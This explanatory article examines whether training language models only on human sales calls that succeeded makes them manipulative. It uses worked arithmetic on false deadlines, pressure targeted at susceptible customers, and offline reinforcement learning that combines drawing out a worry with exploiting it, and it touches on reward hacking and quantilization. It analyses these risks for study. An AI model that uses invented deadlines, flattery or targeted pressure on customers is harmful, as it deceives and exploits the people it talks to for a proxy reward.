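# Does selecting human demonstrations by outcome teach models to manipulate?

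## What does it mean to train a model on the human conversations that succeeded?

Outcome filtering is a way to choose training data for an AI model. Developers collect records of people doing a task, keep the ones that ended in a chosen result, and train the model to copy what those people did. In conversation, the chosen result might be a sale, a changed mind or a happy customer. Good advice can produce these results, but flattery, a false deadline or a lie can too, so it is uncertain what a model learns when it is trained only on the conversations that succeeded.

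Suppose a firm that sells broadband contracts by telephone has 10,000 recorded calls, 2,000 of which ended in a sale. The firm discards the rest, transcribes those 2,000, and trains a language model to talk like the sellers in them. Some companies already build commercial systems in much this way.

### From recordings to a model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Its developer has already trained it on a vast body of writing, so it can hold a conversation before the firm trains it further. The firm's transcripts serve as demonstrations, which are recordings of human behaviour for the model to copy. Training a model to reproduce demonstrations is called imitation learning, or often behavioural cloning in robotics and games research. For language models the usual technique is supervised fine-tuning, which *Deep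 Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes as training a model to imitate desired behaviours from pairs of inputs and outputs. In the sales office, the input is the call up to some moment, and the output is what the seller said next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the seller's actual words a little more probable, and repeats this through each call. The model uses the customer's words as context but does not learn to produce them.

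Much of the attraction is the low cost. Collecting expert demonstrations by hand is slow, expensive and hard to scale, according to the same survey. The firm already has its recordings, and it can look up which calls ended in a sale without anyone having to listen to them.

On its face this is copying, with no pursuit of sales anywhere in it. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two are closer than they look. They call imitation of curated or filtered data the predominant form of supervised fine-tuning, and they connect it to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Their argument carries over to the sales office. Give each call τ a reward R(τ) of 1 if it ended in a sale and 0 if it did not. Write q(τ) for the probability that the firm's human sellers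 produce that call, and p(τ) for the probability that the model does. The model's expected rate of sales is then the average of R(τ) · p(τ)/q(τ) over the calls the human sellers made. Because x is never smaller than 1 + log x, that rate cannot fall below

average of R(τ) · log p(τ) + a constant.

R(τ) is zero for every lost call, so only the sold calls count, and supervised fine-tuning on those calls maximises the quantity that remains. Imitating them therefore raises a lower bound on the model's sales rate. The bound is loose, and it gets looser as the model moves away from the people it copies. Still, a firm that filters by outcome is optimising for sales, if only weakly, whether or not anyone there would describe it that way.

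### Other ways to use the result

The crudest way to use an outcome is to keep the successes and discard the rest. If the outcome is a number, developers can choose the cutoff. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls imitating only the best-scoring x per cent of records percentile behaviour cloning. The broadband firm, for example, might keep the top tenth of its calls by contract value.

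A firm can also keep every call that earned something and give the better ones more weight in training. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, did this with simulated conversations in which a model asks clarifying questions before it answers. They weighted each conversation by its final score, and they object to a simple cut-off because it ignores the difference between a good conversation and an excellent one. Their method applies the final score equally to every turn. Plain filtering also treats all turns alike, since each sentence in a kept call has a weight of one. If a seller explained the tariff honestly for eight minutes and invented a deadline in the ninth, both methods train the model equally to copy the explanation and the lie.

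With labelling, the firm discards nothing. It marks each transcript "sold" or "not sold", trains the model on all 10,000, and includes the "sold" label in the deployed model's input. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a refined version of this method with hard filtering on records of simulated robots learning to move. On records of very mixed quality, labelling averaged 67.0 points against 59.7 for filtering. On more uniform records, the two methods scored about the same. The proposed explanation is that the records left after filtering out 90 per cent of a poor dataset are still too varied for simple imitation.

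In the last variant, the firm selects people by picking its ten best sellers and training on all their calls, including those that didn't end in a sale. This changes what the model copies, because a seller's record over a year is better evidence about the seller than one sale is.

### A harmless case: StarCraft

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tried several of these variants on the same human records. StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that each can see only in part. Its publisher has released millions of recorded games with each player's skill rating, which runs from roughly 0 to 7000. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, kept about 1.4 million games between players rated above 3500, the top 22 per cent. Each game yields two records, one from each player's side. They trained agents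 to imitate the players and then measured how often each agent beat the strongest built-in computer opponent that does not cheat.

| Games the agent imitated | Number of records | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All players rated above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Only players above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Only players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| All players above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

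Filtering by itself made the agent worse. Mathieu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of data, because an agent that has seen only 32,447 records copes badly with situations outside them. The agent did better when it trained on everyone's games first and then on the best players' wins. The researchers trained only one agent per setting, so small gaps deserve little weight, but the gap between 51 and 89 per cent is large. The broadband firm follows the same order by default, because its model learned to talk from people in general long before it was trained on sales calls.

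Labelling the training records gave mixed results. The researchers first labelled each record with the player's rating, then set the rating to the maximum at test time so that the agent would play its best. When they instead labelled records as wins or losses and asked for a win, they noticed no difference, and the agent seemed to ignore the label. They attribute this partly to unpredictable opponents. They also note that a win is weak evidence of good play, since the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

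What such an agent learns from the winners is not a concern, because the software enforces the rules, both players agreed to the contest, and winning is the whole point. A feint that draws the enemy army to the wrong side of the map is a kind of deception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists trickery in games among the cases in which manipulation is plausibly not wrong. The same reasoning does not cover a customer on the telephone, who has not agreed to a contest.

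### Persuasion and manipulation on a sales call

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person room to think them over. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it removes options by force.

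A broadband seller is persuading rationally if they ask how many people share the connection, then explain that the faster plan would end the slow evenings and cost eight pounds more a month. Lying that the customer's current provider is about to leave the area would be manipulation by deception.

An example of flattery is telling a hesitant customer that someone so well informed will obviously want the premium plan. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A pressure tactic pushes for a quick decision, for instance by insisting that the price holds only until the customer hangs up, or by asking a fifth time after four refusals. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, covers fifteen manipulation strategies, including false urgency, two forms of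 sycophancy, fabrication and emotional blackmail.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is disputed, even in ordinary sales talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, often because the influence is hidden. That fits lying, but people also call nagging manipulative, and nagging is plainly visible to its target. If the account is stretched to cover every non-rational influence, it includes dressing smartly for a job interview. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, which also has trouble accounting for nagging, as well as charm. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, though few of its proponents think this covers all cases. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that there is a sharp boundary. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*,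 a review of persuasion by language models, also see no bright line when a speaker selects true facts to support a case, as sellers do most of the time.

The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exempt "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by lawyers, a system is likely to qualify for this exemption if it operates transparently, makes free and informed consent easier and complies with the relevant law.

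In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow described manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and a definition close to his is workable for sales calls. The invented deadline is manipulation under that definition and nearly any other. Charm, persistence and one-sided selection of facts are arguable cases, so any figure for how much manipulation a model has learned depends partly on whether the people counting included them.

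### The worry, and a reply to it

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which is the subverting of someone's judgement, from the harm in its outcome, which depends on whether the person then acts against their own interest. A firm that sorts calls by whether they ended in a sale measures neither. The honest explanation of the tariff and the lie about the rival provider both ended in a contract, so both were included in the 2,000 calls, and training treats them alike. The sale label also does not show whether the customer was glad of the contract a month later. Jones and Bergen mention fine-tuning on human attempts at persuasion as one way models could become persuasive, and suggest that it might act like a reward for success.

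Someone at the firm might reply that a model that copies people should behave no worse than people, and that this one only says the sort of thing the firm's own sellers already say. There is a fair amount of truth in this. Filtering only selects from what sellers did, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) makes the related point that imitating the top records cannot take a model beyond the best performance in the dataset. Leaving out the failures also helps keep a model close to its data, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains, whereas reinforcement learning by trial and error can discover tactics that no seller ever used. If the concern is that a model will invent new ways of exploiting people, outcome filtering looks like one of the milder methods available.

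The reply is weaker for two reasons. First, human sellers who lie may feel ashamed, get a bad reputation or have to face the customer again. Jones and Bergen observe that language models bear none of the social, emotional and reputational costs that usually discourage deception in people. Second, a seller who lied once may have regretted it later, but the transcript of the sale won't show that.

The word "people" is also a problem. A model trained on all 10,000 calls would resemble the firm's sellers in general. Mathieu and colleagues, writing about StarCraft, call this a "smoothed version" of everyone who produced the data. Training on only the 2,000 calls that ended in a sale would produce a model that resembles the sellers as they behaved on those calls. The share of lies and false deadlines in those calls could be the same as in the rest, lower, or higher, depending on how often each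 tactic ends in a sale.

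## What does keeping only the successes do to the tactics a model learns?

Suppose sellers invent a deadline in 1,000 of a new batch of 10,000 sales calls, and 300 of those calls (30 per cent) end in a sale. Of the other 9,000 calls, 1,350 (15 per cent) do. A developer who keeps only the sales is left with 1,650 calls, 300 of which contain a false deadline. The tactic's share has risen from 10 per cent of all calls to 18.2 per cent of the calls that the model copies.

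Now suppose that false deadlines mostly annoy people, and only 10 per cent of the calls containing one end in a sale. The developer keeps 100 of those calls and the same 1,350 others, so the tactic's share falls to 6.9 per cent of the kept calls. In both cases the developer selects calls only by whether they ended in a sale, without anyone listening to them.

### Odds times lift

The general result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let s be the share of calls that use a tactic, a the success rate of those calls, and b the success rate of the rest. Among the successes, the tactic's share is

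s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b).

The share of successes without the tactic has (1 − s)·b on top and the same expression underneath. Dividing one by the other removes the common part and leaves

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × a/b.

The odds are the number of calls with the tactic for each call without it. Filtering multiplies the odds by a/b, the tactic's lift. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the lift is 30/15 = 2, so the odds after filtering are 2 to 9, which means 18.2 per cent of the remaining calls use the tactic. In the version where deadlines annoy people, the lift is two-thirds and the odds fall to 2 to 27.

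When only successful calls are kept, the change in a tactic's share of calls depends on its starting share and on the ratio of its success rate to that of other calls. From the same starting share, a tactic that sells 2 per cent of the time against 1 per cent for other calls grows as much as one that sells 60 per cent of the time against 30. If a tactic succeeds twice as often as other calls, a starting share of 1 per cent rises to almost 2 per cent, and a share of 50 per cent rises to 67, but a tactic that no seller used stays at zero.

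The lift also depends on how well the alternatives work. If the firm trained its honest sellers so well that 35 per cent of their calls ended in a sale, false deadlines would still work 30 per cent of the time, but filtering would reduce their share from 10 per cent to 8.7. A lift of 2 has the same effect whether the tactic is a lie or a clear explanation of the tariff.

A tactic can have lift without causing sales. Sellers might save their false deadlines for customers who are already close to buying, and the share of false deadlines would then be higher among the successes even if the deadlines had no effect.

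The 18.2 per cent describes the training data, and a model that imitated the data perfectly would reproduce it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* puts this formally: fine-tuning on successes alone moves a model towards a version of the original data in which each record is weighted by its reward. A real model sees a limited sample and imitates it imperfectly, so its own rate could be higher or lower. The 18.2 per cent is also a share of calls, not of words. A false deadline takes up a sentence or two of a long conversation, so most of what the model copies from those 300 calls is ordinary talk.

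### The same rule for a single reply

A model does not pick a whole call at once, so it is worth knowing what filtering does at one moment in a conversation.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive this for agents that choose actions in situations. Here the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the seller's next reply. By Bayes' rule again,

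new probability of a reply ∝ old probability of the reply × chance of success after it,

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose a customer says they would like to think about it, and the firm's sellers respond in one of the following ways.

| Reply | How often sellers give it | How often a sale follows | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to call back tomorrow | 60% | 10% | 37.5% |
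| Explain the tariff again | 30% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Invent a deadline | 10% | 40% | 25% |

Multiplying the two middle columns gives 6, 6 and 4 per cent, which add up to 16, and the last column is each product divided by that total. At this moment the false deadline rises from one reply in ten to one in four, a larger increase than in the calls as a whole. The average over all calls can hide such differences. Keeping only the successes might make a tactic more common with hesitant customers and less common with confident ones, and the model would learn to use it on the hesitant ones.

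The "chance of success" in the formula assumes that the rest of the call goes as it usually does with human sellers. Filtering can therefore make a harmless reply more common because of what tends to come after it. If the sellers who ask "are you in a hurry today?" usually go on to invent a deadline, and the deadline works, filtering will make both the question and the invented deadline more common.

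Eysenbach and colleagues analyse the labelling method, but their result also applies to filtering. A perfect learner trained on labelled calls and asked for "sold" would give the same replies as one trained only on the sales, because both reproduce what sellers said in the calls that sold. In practice, the methods differ because learning is imperfect.

They prove that this reweighting never lowers the success rate if the learning is exact. Their title refers to a different situation, in which an agent pursues several goals and the developer pools the records before sorting them by outcome. Pooling averages behaviour meant for different purposes. In one small example with two goals, the agent ended up about 13 per cent worse than it began. In a navigation task where the researchers requested one goal nine times as often as the other, the agent learned a near-optimal route only to the frequent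 goal. Correcting for the averaging improved the median result by a negligible 3 per cent on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but the improvement was about 149 per cent when the researchers skewed the actions in the data. A firm could run into this problem if it tells its model to sell on some calls and to keep the customer happy on others, but not if it wants only sales.

### How far fine-tuning pushes towards sales

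Qin and Springenberg showed that fine-tuning on the successes raises a lower bound on the model's success rate. The sales calls give an idea of how weak that push is. Let m be the share of the model's calls that contain a false deadline, and suppose that nothing else about the calls changes and that customers respond to the model as they did to the sellers. The model's sales rate is then 0.15 + 0.15m. Filling in the numbers, the lower bound is

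0.165 + 0.03 · log(m/0.1) + 0.135 · log((1 − m)/0.9).

Here 0.03 is the proportion of the original calls that included a false deadline and ended in a sale, and 0.135 is the proportion that ended in a sale without a false deadline.

| Share of the model's calls with a false deadline | Sales rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as the sellers) | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 18.2% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 13.4% |
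| 100% | 30.0% | minus infinity |

The bound equals the true sales rate only when the model behaves exactly like the sellers. Fine-tuning maximises the bound, which peaks when the model uses a false deadline in 18.2 per cent of calls, the same share that Bayes' rule gave. A method that maximised the sales rate itself would teach the model to use a false deadline in every call.

Qin and Springenberg make the same point with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always does, so the best strategy is to pull only the right. If the records contain equal numbers of pulls on each, the right lever has a lift of 2 and accounts for two-thirds of the successes. A model that copies the successes will still pull the left lever a third of the time.

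They regard this looseness as a defect, and they propose a weighted form of fine-tuning whose bound tightens as training proceeds, bringing the result closer to full reinforcement learning. For someone worried about manipulation, the looseness looks more like a safety margin, though it also stops the model from dropping tactics that fail. Their derivation also assumes that the model produces only conversations the human sellers could have produced, which leads to a more useful guarantee.

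### A ceiling on any tactic

Go back to the 1,650 calls that the developer kept. Only 1,000 calls in the whole batch contained a false deadline. Even if every one of them had ended in a sale, they could make up no more than 1,000 of the 1,650, which is 60.6 per cent. In general,

share after filtering ≤ share before filtering ÷ fraction of the data kept.

This follows from the formula for the share, because s·a cannot exceed s and the denominator is the fraction of calls that succeeded. The ceiling is far above the 18.2 per cent that a lift of 2 produces, but calculating it does not require knowing the lift. It holds for every behaviour in the data, including ones that nobody at the firm has noticed.

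The milder the selection, the less it can increase a behaviour's share of the training set. If the developer had kept the better half of the calls by some measure, no behaviour's share could have more than doubled, so false deadlines could have risen from 10 per cent to 20 per cent at most. If the developer keeps only the best tenth, a behaviour can become ten times as common, and a tactic that started at 10 per cent could appear in every call in the training set.

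This is the idea behind quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. Taylor was concerned with systems whose goal leaves out something their operators care about, such as a program built to make money on the stock market whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes an ordinary distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by the stated goal, and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of looking for the best action. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that the expected harm from picking from the top 10 per cent is at most 10 times that of the ordinary distribution, and from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times.

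Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies this to demonstrations, which turns it into outcome filtering with an adjustable cutoff.

An example in pounds shows how the guarantee works. Suppose the 10,000 calls harm customers by an average of £2 each in ways that don't appear in the sales record, such as contracts they later regret. In the worst case, all £20,000 of harm occurred in the 1,650 calls that the developer kept, so the average harm in those calls is at most £12.12 (£2 divided by 0.165). If the developer had kept half the calls, the maximum would have been £4. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer if the only unmeasured effects are harms.

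That condition is demanding. An honest seller who talks a customer out of a contract they don't need does some good and makes no sale. Suppose a call can do up to £5 of such unmeasured good, and the average call still does £2 of net harm. The good might then be concentrated in the failed calls, which the developer discarded, and the average would have hidden worse harm in the sales. Carey's version of the theorem allows for this, and the worst case for the kept calls rises from about £12 to about £37. If the unmeasured good has no limit, filtering has no guarantee, and only imitating all the demonstrations keeps one. On a sales floor, the failed calls probably do contain much of the honest advice, so the looser figures seem more realistic to me.

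Carey tested the method on three simple control tasks and games, giving the agents a measured reward that differed from the real aim. In the pinball game, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table forever, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the measured reward but badly on the real aim, and the filtered imitators did better than it on the real aim. Compared with plain imitation of all the records, a filtered imitator trained on the top 1 per cent did clearly better at making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, but filtering did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, one of those two, so it was a poor guide to where filtering would help.

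A firm that filters by sales does not choose what fraction of its calls to keep, because that fraction is its success rate. If a cold-calling operation sells on 1 call in 100, a tactic's share of the kept calls can be up to 100 times its original share, so a tactic used in as few as 1 per cent of calls could appear in every call kept. To lower that limit, the firm would have to count weaker outcomes as successes, for example by also keeping the calls in which the customer asked for a brochure.

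### Repeating the selection

Filtering the same 10,000 calls a second time changes nothing, since every remaining call is already a sale. Filtering can have a further effect if the firm has its model make new calls, records them, and trains it on the ones that end in sales. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that a model trained only on successes can make only limited progress until it produces new samples. Each new batch of calls removes that limit, and the filtering and training start again from the new mix of tactics.

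If the lift stays at 2, the odds double each time.

| Rounds of selection | Odds of a false deadline | Share of calls | Sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 30.8% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47.1% | 22.1% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64.0% | 24.6% |

After ten rounds the share is above 99 per cent. A single round has only a weak effect, but Eysenbach and colleagues show more generally that if a developer keeps selecting for one outcome and collects new data each time, and every update is exact, the agent ends up maximising that outcome.

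Small advantages also compound over repeated rounds. A tactic with a lift of only 1.1 goes from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent in one round, which hardly anyone would notice, and to 22 per cent in ten. The ceiling is no use over several rounds, because the limits for each round multiply. In the sales example, the combined limit passes 100 per cent in the second round.

The same process gradually removes tactics that fail. With a lift of two-thirds, false deadlines would fall from 10 per cent of calls to about 2 per cent in four rounds. All these figures rely on the strong assumption that the lift stays fixed. Customers may grow wary of deadlines once they hear them on every call. Experiments on models retrained on their own successes are better evidence of what happens in practice.

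### Combining pieces of different conversations

Ideal filtering only changes how common each existing behaviour is, however often a firm repeats it. Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of past records, but it can arrive at behaviour that none of them contains. It estimates how much reward will follow each possible action in each situation. It then uses the estimates for one situation to update those for the situations that lead to it, even when they come from different records.

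Suppose a seller's small talk prompts a customer to mention a sick relative who depends on the internet, but the seller moves on and makes no sale. In another call, a customer raises a similar worry unprompted, the seller exaggerates the risk of an outage, and the customer buys. Filtering discards the first call and trains the model to imitate the second. With offline reinforcement learning, the model can learn from both calls that exaggeration sells to worried customers, and that small talk is therefore valuable when it brings out a worry. It can then combine the two tactics, drawing out a worry and exploiting it, even though no seller did both.

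In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) showed that something like this happens with real people, in a harmless setting. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and cook soup. They recorded 20 games between pairs of humans under the normal rules, and 5 more in which one player earned a small reward, unknown to their partner, for moving ingredients onto counters. They then set the agent new tasks. In one, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it, so the agent had to get the partner to do something they had no particular reason to do.

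The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away. In one game that Hong and colleagues describe, the partner dropped their onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The researchers checked the recordings and did not find this tactic, but they did find parts of it, such as a player picking up a plate by mistake and leaving it on a counter.

Hong and colleagues compared their offline reinforcement learning agent with one that imitated all the recordings and one that imitated only the 10 highest-scoring games. In tests with 10 human participants, the reinforcement learning agent scored higher than both, on the normal game and on the new tasks. Ten games is very little data, which may partly explain why the agent trained on only those games did worse. But the agent that imitated all the games also scored lower, and Hong and colleagues attribute this to imitators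 being unable to do better than the humans they copy.

In a second experiment, the agent blocked its partner's path to the onions until the partner went for the more valuable tomatoes, then stepped aside. This time the recordings did include attempts at influence, because one player in each pair knew that tomatoes were worth more. To check that the agent was changing what people did, the researchers also paired it with a scripted partner that fetched onions whatever the agent did, and the agent's advantage over the other methods disappeared.

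A kitchen game is much simpler than a conversation, and Hong and colleagues leave dialogue to later work. They do say that an agent might coach people towards better strategies, or steer them badly if it has the wrong objective, as they think recommender systems already do. Carey's analysis adds a reason for caution about the method, because once a strategy includes even one action that the demonstrators never took, their record can't be used to put an upper bound on the unmeasured harm it could do.

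The separation is less clean for language models than the theory suggests. A model trained on 1,650 sales calls will hold conversations that no seller had, and it may well invent a deadline in a situation where no seller did. It can combine pieces of different calls by accident, but a single round of filtering includes no step that identifies which combinations lead to sales.

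## Were the successes due to the tactic or to the listener?

Suppose a seller invents a deadline and the customer buys. The deadline may have worked, the customer may have decided to buy before the call, or the seller may have been lucky. Selecting by outcome puts the conversation in the training set in all three cases.

### Copying lucky bets

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a small gambling game to show how luck affects this kind of training. A player picks one of three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are bets that lose money on average. The training records come from a player who chose each action a third of the time.

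Suppose a developer keeps only the rounds that paid exactly 1 and trains an agent to copy them. Two-thirds of those rounds used the safe action. The rest used one of the bets, which pays 1 half the time but averages a loss of 2.5. The agent therefore makes that bet a third of the time, and its average result is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17,

although it could have had 1 every time. More records don't help, because the proportions stay the same.

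The developer discarded the rounds in which the bet lost, so everyone who bets in the remaining rounds wins. A sales filter hides failures in the same way. If a false deadline persuades some customers to buy and drives others to cancel the contract they already have, the filter keeps the sales and discards the cancellations.

Paster and colleagues found a similar problem in Connect Four, where players drop tiles into columns to line up four. Their computer opponent played perfectly, except that it failed to block the right-hand column 20 per cent of the time. Half the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player, and half from one that just stacked tiles in the right-hand column. Even if the nearly perfect player won every game, the other would account for about one in six of the recorded wins. On a scale from −1 (always loses) to 1 (always wins), an agent trained on games labelled by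 outcome and asked for a win scored 0.80, and a version with a simpler neural network scored 0.24.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups the records by what the player did, leaving out luck, and labels each record with its group's average result. It scored 0.99 with both networks. A sales firm could do something similar by labeling each call that used a false deadline with the success rate of all such calls, including failures. The model would then stop copying lucky mistakes. But if false deadlines did sell best, a model asked for the best result would learn to use one on every call.

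### When copying successes is reliable

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which an agent trained on records labelled with their results will achieve the result its user requests. The records must contain that result often enough from every starting situation, and an action must almost always have the same effect in the same situation. The agent must also keep its target consistent by subtracting what it has already earned. The results are essentially the same for training on only the top few per cent of records.

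They also put a limit on the shortfall. Let α be the smallest share of records, from any starting situation, that reach the requested result. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out unpredictably, and H the number of steps. The agent's average result then falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

For calls with 20 exchanges and a sales rate of 16.5 per cent, as in the earlier batch, the formula limits the shortfall to about 32 sales per call if customers do something unpredictable in just one exchange in 100. A call can produce only one sale, so this limit guarantees nothing. The formula would give a meaningful guarantee only if customers were unpredictable in fewer than about 3 exchanges in 10,000. It describes the worst case, and a real model may do much better.

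In one of their examples, which resembles the two levers, sellers use one pitch in 10 per cent of calls, and it sells 90 per cent of the time. They use another pitch in the remaining calls, and it sells 10 per cent of the time. Each pitch produces half the sales, so a model that copies the successful calls will use each pitch half the time.

The theorem allows the starting situation to vary at random, so some customers can be keener than others, provided the model can tell them apart from the start. If it can't, it has no way to distinguish a customer's keenness from luck.

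### Credit for an easy customer

Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers, of whom 500 are ready to buy. Of those 500, 60 per cent buy regardless of what the seller says. Of the other 500, 10 per cent buy. Sellers pressure 100 of the ready customers and nobody else.

| Customers | Calls | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ready, pressed | 100 | 60 |
| Ready, not pressed | 400 | 240 |
| Not ready, not pressed | 500 | 50 |

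Pressure appears in 10 per cent of the calls but in 17.1 per cent of the sales (60 of 350). Its lift is almost 1.9, even though it had no effect on sales.

The effect of filtering depends on what the model can tell about the customer. If readiness shows in the transcript before the seller applies any pressure, the model can learn separate habits for customers who were ready and those who weren't, and filtering changes neither habit. Sellers pressed 100 of the 500 ready customers, and pressure appears in 60 of the 300 sales to them, so the share is 20 per cent both before and after filtering. Sellers pressed none of the other customers, so that share stays at zero.

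If the transcripts don't show which customers were ready to buy, perhaps because the sellers heard it in the customer's voice and the transcription lost it, the model can't tell the two groups apart and will press 17.1 per cent of each. Out of 1,000 new customers, it will press about 86 who aren't ready to buy, although no human seller pressed such customers. A model trained on all the calls without filtering would also fail to distinguish the groups, but it would press only about 50 unready customers.

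This can even reduce the firm's sales. Suppose unready customers never buy when pressured, though the records contain no such cases because no seller pressured them. The human sellers made 350 sales per 1,000 calls, and the filtered model would make about 341. Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee against a lower success rate assumes that the model has all the information the sellers used to make their choices.

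In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) found this kind of false credit in conversations on Crisis Text Line, a service where volunteer counsellors text with people in distress. Counsellors' messages were more positive in the conversations that people later rated as helpful. An upbeat tone may help, or it may be easier to be upbeat with someone whose problem is easier to solve.

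To separate the effect of the tactic from that of the listener, Zhang and colleagues measured the habits of 4,861 counsellors in half of each one's conversations and their results in the other half. They also compared only counsellors working the same shift, since the service assigns people to counsellors at random within a shift. After these corrections, they attributed the link between positive tone and good outcomes largely to circumstances. Writing longer messages and echoing the other person's words still looked promising for improving ratings. The study concerns counsellors' general habits, so it doesn't rule out that a kind word helps at a particular moment. But a developer who kept only the highly rated conversations would have taught a model to be more cheerful, with little reason to think the cheerfulness would help anyone.

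A phrase can get false credit for the success that prompted it. Zhang and colleagues point out that counsellors say "you're welcome" after people thank them, so the phrase may well be more common in good conversations without making them good. They also warn that matching conversations on visible features, such as the topic, can't correct for unrecorded ones, such as the person's state of mind.

A firm could find out whether pressure works by having sellers press customers chosen at random, but this would mean deliberately lying to some of them. Testing on language models playing customers avoids this, but would make pressure look more effective than it is, because the simulated customers resist less than real people who don't buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with the real ones in 2,790 sales chats run by a Chinese matchmaking service, 793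 of which ended in payment. Chen's earlier attempts to draw causal conclusions from such records had failed. The simulated customers behaved much like the people who eventually paid, but not like those who didn't. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1 per cent of the replies Chen sampled, compared with 13.5 per cent for their simulated counterparts. After a sales pitch, simulated customers went on considering the offer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for real ones.

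False credit need not build up when a model learns from its own calls. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that when an agent learns from its own experience, no hidden factor influences both what it does and how well it does. The model in the example would press ready and unready customers equally often, and each group would buy at its usual rate. Pressure would then have a lift of 1, so further rounds of selection would leave it at 17.1 per cent and would not bring it back down to 10.

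### Pressing only the people it works on

Now suppose that pressure does affect sales, raising them with some customers and lowering them with others. Sellers use it in 10 per cent of calls, regardless of the customer. One customer in five is susceptible to pressure. An honest call sells to 20 per cent of customers, whether or not they are susceptible, while pressure sells to 60 per cent of susceptible customers and 10 per cent of the rest. In 10,000 calls, this gives the following sales.

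| Customers | Sales with pressure | Sales without pressure | Pressure's share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 susceptible | 120 | 360 | 25% |
| 8,000 others | 80 | 1,440 | 5.3% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |

Overall, high-pressure and honest calls both sell 20 per cent of the time. The lift of pressure is therefore exactly 1, and by the odds-times-lift rule filtering can't change its overall share. An auditor who counted false deadlines before and after filtering would find them in 10 per cent of calls both times and might reasonably conclude that the filter was harmless. But a model that could recognise susceptible customers would learn to press 25 per cent of them and about 5 per cent of the others, whereas the sellers pressed 10 per cent of each group.

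Checking the model's own calls could be even more misleading. Susceptible customers account for 24 per cent of the sales but only 20 per cent of the people who answer the phone. With the usual mix of customers, the model would use pressure in 9.2 per cent of its calls, slightly less than the human sellers did.

If the model couldn't recognise susceptible customers, it would press 10 per cent of customers, susceptible or not, as the sellers did. Recognising them more accurately therefore makes the targeting problem worse, although it makes the false credit problem milder. The table shows both examples, including a middle case in which a cue in the conversation correctly identifies the customer's group 80 per cent of the time.

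| How well the model can identify the customer's group | False credit: unready customers it presses | Targeting: susceptible customers it presses |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17.1% | 10% |
| Correctly 80% of the time | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Perfectly | 0% | 25% |

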